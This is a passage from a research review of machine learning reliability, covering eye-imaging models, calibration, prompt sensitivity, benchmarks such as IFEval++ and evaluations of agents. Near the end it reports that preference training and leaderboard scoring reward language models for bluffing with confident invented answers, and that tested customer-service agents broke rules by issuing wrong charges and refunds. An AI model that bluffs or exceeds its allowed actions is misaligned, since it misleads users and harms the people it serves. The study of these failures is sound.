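Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of model in *FOCUS*, using ten public datasets from several countries. They kept each image network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its representation. General networks had an average AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.667 for eye-specific ones. The gap was widest on Brazilian photographs taken with mobile phones, where general networks scored 0.754 and eye-specific ones 0.592, though that dataset also has different patients. On one Indian dataset, eye-specific networks did better,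 scoring 0.918 compared with 0.846 for general ones.

This gap is much larger than those in the other studies. One likely reason is that Restrepo and colleagues did not fine-tune the image networks, whereas Hou and colleagues and Isztl and colleagues did. A representation that works poorly with a simple classifier may still be a good starting point for further training.

Medical training did help language models that accept images. Without task-specific training, medical models of this kind averaged an AUROC of 0.803, compared with 0.658 for general ones. The most direct comparison is between Gemma-3-27B and its medical relative, MedGemma-27B, because both have 27 billion weights. The medical version had a higher AUROC (0.777 compared with 0.648) and a lower calibration error (0.19 compared with 0.57). The general models were all openly available, such as Gemma and Qwen, so the results do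 not show how the strongest commercial systems would perform.

Without any training on the individual datasets, the medical language models matched the general image networks on diabetic retinopathy (0.868 and 0.867). On glaucoma, they scored only 0.656, compared with 0.742 for the general image networks. Restrepo and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on two Brazilian datasets. This lowered calibration error by 0.040 on new images from the same source but by only 0.018 on other datasets, and barely changed AUROC on either.

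None of these three studies includes Plex or repeats its full set of tests. They show that general pretraining is now hard to beat for detecting common eye diseases, while specialised pretraining still does better on some finer or less direct signs of disease.

A model can also be specialised in one field and general across the tasks within it. *VOLMO* (2026) presents a language model for eye care, with two billion weights, that can screen for conditions, describe images and write treatment plans. Its developers compared it with copies of RETFound that they had fine-tuned separately for each condition and task. By their own results, the single model was better at screening for eight of 12 conditions, so tuning RETFound for each condition still helped with some of them.

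## Whether reliability is one property of a model

Plex had the best average rank in its developers' comparisons, but simpler or more specialised methods beat it on several tasks. Reliability might be a single quality that the tests measure imperfectly, or a name for several abilities. If it is a single quality, a few tests can predict how a model will do on the rest, and work on one weakness should help with the others. If it is several abilities, researchers have to test each one, and developers may have to trade some of one for more of another.

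### Pretraining loss as a predictor

Tran and colleagues tested whether they could predict a vision model's reliability from pretraining alone. They correlated the models' training loss on JFT and on three other datasets with the overall reliability score and the scores for its three areas.

| Score | Loss on JFT (pretraining) | Loss on CIFAR-10 | Loss on CIFAR-100 | Loss on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
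| Overall | −0.977 | −0.494 | −0.517 | −0.566 |
| Robust generalisation | −0.973 | −0.909 | −0.965 | −0.957 |
| Uncertainty | −0.762 | 0.173 | −0.271 | 0.038 |
| Adaptation | −0.982 | −0.376 | −0.360 | 0.440 |

Lower loss is better, so a correlation of −1 would mean that the score rises in a perfect straight line as the loss falls. The squared correlation is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. For the loss on JFT, that share is 95% for the overall score but only 58% for uncertainty. Tran and colleagues conclude that fitting the pretraining data well is one of the most important ingredients of reliability.

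They also compared each measure separately with the loss on held-out pretraining images. Most measures were closely related to this loss. The correlation was 0.99 for open set recognition, stronger than for selective prediction, which suggests that detecting unfamiliar images depends more on the quality of a model's predictions than its classification as an "uncertainty" task implies.

The exceptions were the two calibration measures, calibration error and calibration AUROC. Calibration error is a plausible exception because a weak model can still be well calibrated.

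The last three columns of the table also fit poorly with the idea that reliability is a single property. Loss on those datasets was closely related to robust generalisation but had little relation to uncertainty. On ImageNet, models that fitted the training images more closely tended to do worse at adaptation.

### How a high correlation can hide a trade-off

Suppose a developer has two versions of a model at each of three sizes, and scores them on accuracy and on detecting unfamiliar images:

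| Model | Accuracy | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Small, version A | 71 | 59 |
| Small, version B | 69 | 61 |
| Medium, version A | 81 | 69 |
| Medium, version B | 79 | 71 |
| Large, version A | 91 | 79 |
| Large, version B | 89 | 81 |

Across all six models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.97, but at every size the more accurate version is worse at detection. A developer who can run only one size therefore has to choose between better accuracy and better detection, which the overall correlation doesn't show.

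The largest vision model in the Plex experiments had about 15 times as many weights as the smallest. Size could have improved nearly every measure at once, even if the measures had little else in common. The correlations are good evidence that a better-pretrained model of this kind will usually be more reliable overall, which helps a developer choose a model before fine-tuning. They are much weaker evidence that a method that improves one part of reliability will improve the others.

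Correlations from a few models are also imprecise. If ten unrelated models had a correlation of −0.762, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from −0.94 to −0.25, and for −0.977, from −0.99 to −0.90. Plex's models shared a basic design and much of their training data, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

### Consistency as a by-product of accuracy

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for language models. They define robustness as giving the same answer when a question changes in form but not in meaning, and they argue that it appears by itself once a model has mastered a task.

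They tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is favourable, and the hardest was GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Each example appeared in 24 configurations. Some reworded the question, some changed the worked examples in the prompt, some added random characters, and others changed the temperature, which here controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers. The experiment produced about 130,000 answers. The measure of robustness was strict:

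Robustness = examples with 24 matching answers / all examples

Matching answers count toward robustness even if they are all wrong. Across model-dataset pairs, performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness. The fitted line had a slope of 1.05, so ten more points of performance went with about 10.5 more points of robustness.

On IMDB, all nine models scored between 95% and 97%, and between 81% and 94% of their answers stayed the same across all 24 versions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare this with a model that has the same chance of success, p, on every attempt. Such a model would get all 24 versions right with probability p²⁴, which is only about 0.5% when p is 0.8. For the models' scores on IMDB, this baseline was between 33% and 54%.

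The researchers also analysed results from ToRR, an existing benchmark of ten datasets about reading tables. Most of its tasks require a written answer instead of a choice between options. The correlation between performance and robustness on ToRR was 0.91.

The comparison with chance assumes that every question is equally hard, which makes the models' consistency look more surprising than it is. Suppose a model always gets the same 90% of yes-or-no questions right and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 95%, and it answers about 90% of the questions consistently, far above the 29% that the baseline predicts. This fits the researchers' explanation that an easy question stays easy however it is worded, but it also means that much of the measured robustness reflects the models' accuracy.

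Models with similar accuracy can still differ in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b performed within one percentage point of each other, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, a six-point gap in performance came with a 40-point gap in robustness.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, since it should improve as performance does. The gpt-oss results are a good reason to keep measuring it, because a company comparing the two models only by their accuracy on BoolQ would have missed a large difference. The experiments also tested only light changes to prompts and, apart from the ToRR results, included no closed models. They provide little evidence of how a model would perform on images from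 a hospital's new cameras or on an attacker's inputs.

The findings also give only partial support to the idea that reliability is a property of a model. Two parts of reliability improved together, but mainly because some tasks were easier than others. A model that is consistent on film reviews may be erratic on graduate-level science, so calling it robust without naming the task would be misleading.

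### Confidence scores for different kinds of failure

Researchers can look for trade-offs more directly by keeping the network fixed and changing only how they measure its confidence. Tran and colleagues mostly varied the model and kept the confidence measure the same.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* compares confidence scores from four fields that had developed separately: detecting misclassified images, detecting unfamiliar ones, selective prediction, and estimating uncertainty. Methods in all four are meant to stop a classifier from failing silently, but each field had its own tests. Tests of unfamiliar inputs, for instance, count flagging changed data as a success whether or not the classifier makes a mistake. In the retina example, flagging a scan from a new camera would count as a success even if the diagnosis was right and a doctor then reviewed the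 scan unnecessarily.

The researchers therefore judged every score by the errors that remain after a classifier rejects its least confident predictions. They averaged the error rate over all rejection rates τ:

Average remaining error = ∫ [1 − A(τ)] dτ

A(τ) is the accuracy on the predictions kept, as in the accuracy–rejection curve. The tests used six training datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides, with corrupted images, unseen subclasses and entirely new classes. These are some results for a vision Transformer, using the two scores that mattered most in the Plex experiments:

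| Test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from the training source | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Unseen subclasses of ImageNet objects | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100, with house numbers as new classes | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| House numbers, with some digits held out as new classes | 14.7% | 12.4% |

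The figures are high in the tests with new classes because every prediction about an unfamiliar image counts as an error. The researchers left misclassified familiar images out of those tests.

The Mahalanobis distance did better than softmax confidence on most tests with new classes but worse on every test without them. This is probably because it measures how unusual an image is, while many ordinary mistakes involve typical images that fall between two similar classes. A developer who chose it for its success at detecting new classes would be less able to detect ordinary mistakes than with softmax confidence.

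These results also support part of the case for generality. Softmax confidence, sometimes averaged with Monte Carlo dropout, was the best or nearly the best score on familiar data and on every shift except new classes. None of the more elaborate methods beat it across the whole range, so Plex's default was a sensible choice for someone who must pick one score.

Rounding error may have hurt the vision Transformer's reputation. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, and a very confident model produces many that round to exactly one, which leaves no way to rank those predictions. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the vision Transformer's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones from 85.9% to 94.9%.

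Finding errors is also different from making fewer of them. ConfidNet, which trains an extra component to estimate confidence, separated right answers from wrong ones better than Monte Carlo dropout did on CIFAR-100. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, so its average remaining error was 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

### Specialised uncertainties

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) widened this kind of comparison to 19 methods and 13 tasks. They added each method to a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet and ran the best settings five times. The methods included ordinary ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, and both final layers that Tran and colleagues had tried in Plex. When a method produced many possible forecasts for an image, they tried up to 14 ways of turning them into a single score and used the best.

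No method led on everything. The results on ImageNet show how much the best choice depended on the task:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate corrupted images from clean ones | The Mahalanobis distance did best |
| Rank images by how much people disagree about them | Nearly all methods had rank correlations of 0.37–0.46, and the Mahalanobis distance had almost none |
| Separate right answers from wrong ones | Two evidential methods did best, and most others were within 0.014 AUROC of a plain network |
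| Stay accurate after abstaining | Nearly all methods scored above 0.91, and the evidential methods lost their lead |
| Match confidence to accuracy | Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation were much better than the plain network |

Evidential methods train a network to output a distribution over possible forecasts. They led at detecting their own errors but made more errors than other methods, so they lost that lead when the evaluation also measured accuracy.

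Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one constant, chosen using held-out data. This can greatly improve calibration while barely changing how the model ranks its predictions by confidence. The Laplace approximation, which estimates uncertainty in the final layer's weights, also improved calibration much more than ranking. Calibration and ranking are therefore separate abilities, and improving one need not affect the other.

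The researchers had fitted the Mahalanobis method, one of the specialised winners, using ImageNet images with the same corruptions at the same severity as in the main test. This helped it in that test, but its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. A score designed for one kind of unfamiliar image may thus fail on a slightly different kind.

Across the methods, most pairs of measures were only moderately correlated. This study and the Plex analysis varied different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Tran and colleagues compared models that differed in size and pretraining, which tend to affect every measure. Mucsányi and colleagues used the same network throughout, so their comparison resembles the one between versions A and B at a single size.

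Some of the disagreement between tasks may be noise, because small random differences can decide the order when most methods score almost the same. The near-ties also make specialisation less important in practice. A developer who only needs a model to abstain from doubtful predictions would lose little by using a plain network. Choosing a specialised method matters more for calibration and for detecting changed images.

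Rankings also failed to carry over between datasets. On nine of the 13 tasks, the rank correlation between results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.5 or less. As the researchers corrupted ImageNet images more severely, accuracy fell below 25%, but the typical method could still separate right answers from wrong ones almost as well. On CIFAR-10, the two abilities declined together, so they would have seemed closely linked if the researchers had tested only on that dataset.

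Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether methods can separate uncertainty in the data from uncertainty in the model. This is usually done by splitting the entropy of the average forecast, as in the example of the two coins. On ImageNet, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that allow this split, so they carried mostly the same information. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this would produce a correlation of at most 0.45.

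Two separate scores did better, with a rank correlation of only 0.15 between a plain network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis distance. The researchers conclude that "there is no general uncertainty" and recommend choosing an estimator for a precisely stated task. De Jong and colleagues followed up the study by training on reduced datasets, where a model's lack of knowledge should matter more. Mucsányi and colleagues replicated part of that work.

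### When one improvement causes another problem

A training method can also improve one measure of reliability while worsening another. Adversarial training makes a model more accurate on images that an attacker has altered, but less accurate on ordinary ones. Some ways of altering training images help a model classify corrupted photographs but make it worse at recognising images that belong to no known class. These goals are in tension because the model has to ignore some changes to an image and notice others.

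Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, set out to find a method that would improve five measures at once. They compared it with existing methods on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Error on corrupted images | Changed answers between similar images | Error under attack | Calibration error | AUROC for anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50.0% | 10.7% | 96.8% | 31.2% | 77.7% |
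| Mixup | 48.0% | 9.5% | 97.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 51.5% | 11.3% | 97.2% | 15.2% | 90.3% |
| PixMix | 30.5% | 5.7% | 92.9% | 8.1% | 89.3% |

Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. It more than halved calibration error but lowered the AUROC for anomaly detection by six points. The blended labels may lower the model's confidence on all images, which would correct overconfidence without helping to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Outlier Exposure trains the model to be uncertain about a large collection of unrelated images. It was the best method for detecting anomalies but slightly increased the error on corrupted images.

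PixMix instead mixes training images with complicated pictures that belong to no class. These pictures are 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images designed to strongly activate particular parts of a neural network. PixMix may first apply an ordinary change to a training image, such as a rotation. It then mixes the image for a random number of rounds, up to four. Each round combines the image with either one of the complicated pictures or an altered copy of the original, by addition or multiplication. The label stays the same, so the network learns to recognise the object despite the added patterns.

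PixMix improved all five measures on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It came within about a point of Outlier Exposure at detecting anomalies, without needing a collection of known outliers. This shows that the trade-offs in earlier methods were avoidable. But the improvements were very uneven, and a model with 92.9% error under attack would still be useless for defence. On ImageNet, accuracy under the same kind of attack fell to zero for every method tested.

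PixMix makes a general training method more plausible, but it does not show that reliability is one quality, because one method can improve several separate qualities at once. Mixup is more informative because it improved some aspects of reliability and worsened others, which could not happen if reliability were a single quality.

### Reliability for a particular user

Software engineers define reliability for stated requirements and conditions of use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that researchers should judge language models the same way. On this view, even a complete set of abilities would not determine how reliable a model is, because users ask it to do different things.

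Engineers call the mix of requests a system receives in use its operational profile. If P(x) is the probability of request x, and F(x) is 1 when the system fails on that request and 0 otherwise, then

Failure rate = Σ_x P(x) F(x)

Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests for one task and 20% for another. If 95% of a user's requests are for the first task and 5% are for the second, the model fails on 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95% of them. For another user, whose split is 20% and 80%, it fails on 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.2%. The same model fails more than eight times as often for the second user.

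The mix can also change which model is better. Suppose model B fails on 3% of requests for the first task and 10% for the second:

| Model | User with a 95/5 split | User with a 20/80 split | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.95% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| B | 3.35% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

The first user should choose A and the second should choose B. A benchmark that weights both tasks equally would rank B above A for everyone.

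Real models can vary this much between similar tasks. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. With the same two splits, its expected scores would be 89.1% and 62.3%. In the evaluation, changing the assumed mix also greatly changed the model's estimated reliability, but the mixes were illustrative, not measured from real users.

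Many benchmarks estimate failure rates poorly because their designers deliberately choose difficult cases. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to decide whether a system is good enough to accept. A study of nine large IBM software products illustrates the difference. About a third of the faults it recorded would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

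HANS, the set of sentences on which shortcuts fail, is a test for finding faults. BERT's 4% accuracy on one part of it revealed a serious weakness, but how much this matters to a user depends on how often such sentences occur in their work. The same applies to tests of rewording. Zhao cites a study in which reformatting a prompt changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, but the effect on users depends on which formats they use.

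Stress tests can help estimate a model's failure rate if researchers correct for how they chose the cases. Suppose they test model A on 500 examples of each task and find five failures on the first and 100 on the second. The raw failure rate is 10.5%, which is wrong for both users. But the researchers can weight the separate results by each user's mix of tasks to get the correct rates of 1.95% and 16.2%. They cannot do this for a kind of request that the test left out. An average also cannot predict how often the model will fail against an attacker, who can choose the requests most likely to cause a failure.

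Tran and colleagues could reply that developers often release a model before anyone knows how people will use it. A broad suite is still useful for comparing models then, and Zhao accepts that benchmarks have this use. If model C failed on 0.5% of requests for the first task and 15% for the second, it would be better than A however users split their requests between the two tasks. The same is true of any model that leads on every task, as long as users' requests within each task resemble those in the suite.

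Plex did not lead on some tasks, including those on toxic comments. A company that wants a model for one task therefore needs the results for each task as well as the average.

The reply is much weaker when a user has to decide whether even the best available model is good enough. That decision requires enough test cases that represent the intended use. A hospital would need at least 299 independent, representative cases with no failures to be 95% confident that a model failed on fewer than 1% of its patients. It would also have to define failure in advance, and test again after a substantial change in the patients or the model.

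Such evidence can be hard to collect. Some groups of users are small, privacy rules limit what a company can record, and the way people use a model changes over time. Zhao presents the approach as a research programme that nobody has yet validated as a whole. Until a hospital has cases of its own, a broad suite may be the best guide to which model to try first, but the hospital cannot learn from it how often that model will fail.

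## Language models and agents used without task training

Plex needed a round of fine-tuning for every dataset. Companies that use large language models such as GPT-5 usually skip this step. They send the model an instruction along with the input, and the same weights handle every request. If z is the instruction, the predictive distribution becomes

p(y | z, x)

The decathlon model of 2018 already worked this way, and TabPFN does something similar by taking a table's labelled rows as input. These models come closer to general reliability than Plex did in one respect, which is that their weights don't change between tasks.

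However, somebody still has to write the instruction, or prompt, and its wording can change the answers. A developer who tries 20 prompts on labelled examples and keeps the best one is tuning for the task, even though the weights stay fixed. The best prompt's score can also overstate its accuracy. If all 20 prompts have a true accuracy of 80% and the developer tests each on a different set of 100 examples, the best one would score about 87% by luck alone. A model that needed no such search would have to answer well however a user phrased the request.

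### Ten versions of one instruction

IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. By 2025 the best models scored close to the maximum, and GPT-5 met every requirement in 95.9% of the prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models still score this well after small changes to the prompts.

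One study started with 48 prompts that specify a length. It combined each prompt with "at least", "at most" and "around", and with word counts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, which produced 10,944 prompts. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fail many prompts it had passed.

The full benchmark, IFEval++, includes nine variants of each original prompt, written by a language model. Three reword the request, and three add a further requirement that doesn't conflict with the original one and doesn't count towards the score. The last three change the requirement or the task slightly, so a request for a blog post of at least 400 words might become a request for one of around 450. Another model, with access to the scoring code, checked the variants. In a trial, it caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts.

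A model passes a group only if it meets the requirements in the original and all nine variants:

Reliable@10 = groups with ten passes / 541

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy on IFEval | Reliable@10 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
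| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

Some fall in score is unavoidable because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten in 66% of the groups (0.959¹⁰), but its actual score was higher. The same calculation for Qwen3-0.6B gives 0.4%, far below its actual 22.2%. Failures therefore tend to cluster in the same groups, and the models are less erratic than the strict score suggests. Still, GPT-5 failed at least one version in more than a fifth of the groups, compared with only 4% of the original prompts.

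Wording was not the main difficulty either. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups. This fell to 88.7% with the changed requirements and 86.5% with the added requirements. Part of the overall drop therefore comes from variants that are harder to satisfy, not from sensitivity to phrasing. The strict score still captures something that accuracy misses, since Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval but seventh on Reliable@10.

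Dong and colleagues tried several remedies, including predicting whether a model would follow a prompt before it wrote anything, so that a service could choose a better prompt. Qwen3-8B's rating of its own confidence predicted this with an AUROC of only 0.549. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state reached 0.757, but training it required 400 labelled prompts.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on variants of IFEval prompts steadily improved its Reliable@10, while fine-tuning on general instructions slightly lowered the score. The researchers had to know which weakness to train against, as with the repair of BERT on HANS.

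The most effective remedy was to generate several answers and keep one that met the requirements. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B did with one. This works because a program can check an answer's word count, but a hospital has no program that can pick the right diagnosis out of three.

### Prompt wording in small models

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Their analysis of prompt wording covers the ten trained to follow instructions. They tested each on 500 examples from each of five benchmarks. SST-2 and MNLI come from GLUE, AG News involves sorting news stories by topic, and ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro contain multiple-choice questions.

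The researchers gave every example to the models in five ways. Four of the prompts paraphrased the instruction, moved it, added three worked examples or left it implicit. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of these four, here in percentage points:

| Model | Weights (billions) | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 20.2 | 11.0 | 41.4 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
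| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.1 | 2.8 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 50.0 | 25.4 | 37.4 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.6 | 9.6 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

Larger models were not reliably steadier. The rank correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the benchmarks, and none was statistically significant. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the results may not apply to much larger systems. But individual models differed widely, and a developer who chose Mistral-7B for film reviews could lose half its accuracy by picking the wrong prompt.

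Stable accuracy across prompt wordings on one task also doesn't carry over to another. Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy barely changed with the wording on film reviews but varied by 61 points on news topics. A small spread can also mean that a model does badly with every prompt, as Mistral-7B did on MMLU-Pro, with about 28% accuracy.

The fifth prompt changed the output format. On the multiple-choice questions, it asked the models to reason step by step before answering. The average accuracy of five models on ARC-Challenge then appeared to fall from 79.6% to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring program caused the drop because it looked for the answer letter at the start of the text, where the models had written words such as "Let" or "First". When the researchers had the models add a final letter to the same reasoning, average accuracy was 80.8%.

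The same problem may explain part of the largest spread in the audit, which was 91.6 points on SST-2 for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model trained to reason at length. The test allowed only 32 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer for most prompts, which left little room for reasoning. Reliability claims about language models therefore also depend on the program that reads the answers.

### Three ways to read confidence from a language model

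An image classifier gives each class a probability. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer y with n tokens is the product

p(y | z, x) = p(y₁ | z, x) · p(y₂ | z, x, y₁) · ... · p(yₙ | z, x, y₁, ..., yₙ₋₁)

The probability a language model gives a response is the probability of that exact wording. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It is Paris" 0.3 and "Lyon" 0.2. Its probability for Paris as the answer is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Real answers can have thousands of wordings, and all their probabilities would have to be added in the same way.

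Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty because the answer is a single letter, but researchers still have to decide what to do with the probability that the model assigns to other tokens. If a model assigns 0.30 to A, 0.10 to the other three letters combined, and 0.60 to words such as "The", its raw confidence in A is 0.30. Its confidence in A among the four valid answers is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

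Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed the calibration error by an average of 0.149 across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B's error on SST-2 was 0.891 with the raw figure and 0.066 with the other. Researchers report both under the same name, so two papers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works even when a company does not let users see token probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the results were poor:

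| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, token probabilities | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 49.7% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 8.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 31.5% | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 12.5% | 70.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 19.2% | 60.8% |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. A hospital that followed Chow's rule and deferred whenever stated confidence fell below a threshold would have deferred far too rarely. On the four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often no worse calibrated than token probabilities, but it failed where the models were least accurate, which is where users most need it.

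Sometimes a model gives no usable confidence value. With one paraphrased prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable value on only 0.2% of the SST-2 examples. It did much better with most other prompts, so a test with a single wording could have missed the problem.

The remaining method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it answers, and measure how often the answers agree. If nine answers out of ten mean "Canberra", the confidence is 0.9. This method works even when the same answer is worded in different ways, but ten answers take ten times as much computation as one, and a program has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

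*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this method can miss consistent errors. A model that has learned a common human misconception could give the same wrong answer ten times. Agreement would then indicate certainty even though the answer is wrong, as it does when all the members of an ensemble share a mistake.

A developer who wants one language model for many decisions therefore has to choose a confidence score, as Plex's developers did, but with less reason to trust a default. Token probabilities work best for short answers from a fixed list, and agreement among repeated answers works best for short factual questions. For an agent that has spent an hour editing files, the only score available may be the agent's own stated confidence.

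### Training and tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on people's preferences between answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how this can damage calibration. People often prefer fluent, confident answers, so the training rewards plausible inventions over admissions of ignorance, and the model learns to sound sure whether or not it is right. The size of the effect depends on what a developer rewards, and training that rewarded accurate confidence should improve calibration.

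*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most benchmarks create a similar incentive by rewarding models for bluffing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. In terms of Chow's rule, such a test penalizes deferral as much as a mistake.

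Suppose two models know the same things and face 100 questions. Model A answers them all and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B abstains on the 30 it is least sure about, eight of which it would have got right, so it gets 52 right and 18 wrong. An ordinary leaderboard ranks Model A first, although it makes more than twice as many mistakes as Model B.

A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If each mistake costs w points, answering is worthwhile only when

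p − w(1 − p) > 0, or equivalently p > w/(1 + w)

With a penalty of w = 1 for each wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident, and Model A would score 20 and Model B 34. With w = 3, the threshold is 75%. The test would have to state the penalty in the prompt, because no single threshold suits every user.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Companies use several of the others to advertise new models. Google, for instance, reported results on GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scoring rules of these tests favour guessing, but it is less clear how much they contribute to false answers in practice, since developers also use private tests and can reward abstention in training whatever the public leaderboards measure.

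### What changes when a model acts

An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, a program that carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results. The agent may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can make later steps fail. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and the agent can't repair its mistakes, it completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

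Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files.
- τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers kept 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained errors.

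The researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its work. Another language model checked whether the agent had broken any rules.

| Dimension | Main findings |
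|---|---|
| Consistency | All the agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another. They chose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely |
| Robustness | Most agents coped with failed tools and changed formats, but some were much more sensitive than others to reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration had improved in recent models. The ability to tell successes from failures had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
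| Safety | The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were usually better calibrated and more robust but often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

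The predictability results are another reason to treat calibration and ranking as separate abilities. The calibration results also suggest that recent training has not simply made models more overconfident. Anthropic's Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks.

Faulty answer keys can distort this measure. When a benchmark wrongly marks a correct solution as a failure, the agent's high confidence looks like overconfidence. Removing the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks improved predictability for almost every agent.

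### Working out consistency

To measure whether an agent's results vary, Rabanser and colleagues calculate the success rate p̂ for each task and average the following over all tasks:

Outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs has p̂ = 0.8 and a consistency score of 0.6², or 0.36. Five successes in ten give the lowest score, 0. Ten successes give the highest score, 1, but so do ten failures, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

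Consistency can matter a great deal even when two agents are equally accurate. Suppose each succeeds 60% of the time. The first always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, so its consistency is 1, and a company can identify those 40 tasks and give them to people. The second has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.04, and there is no group of tasks the company can safely give it.

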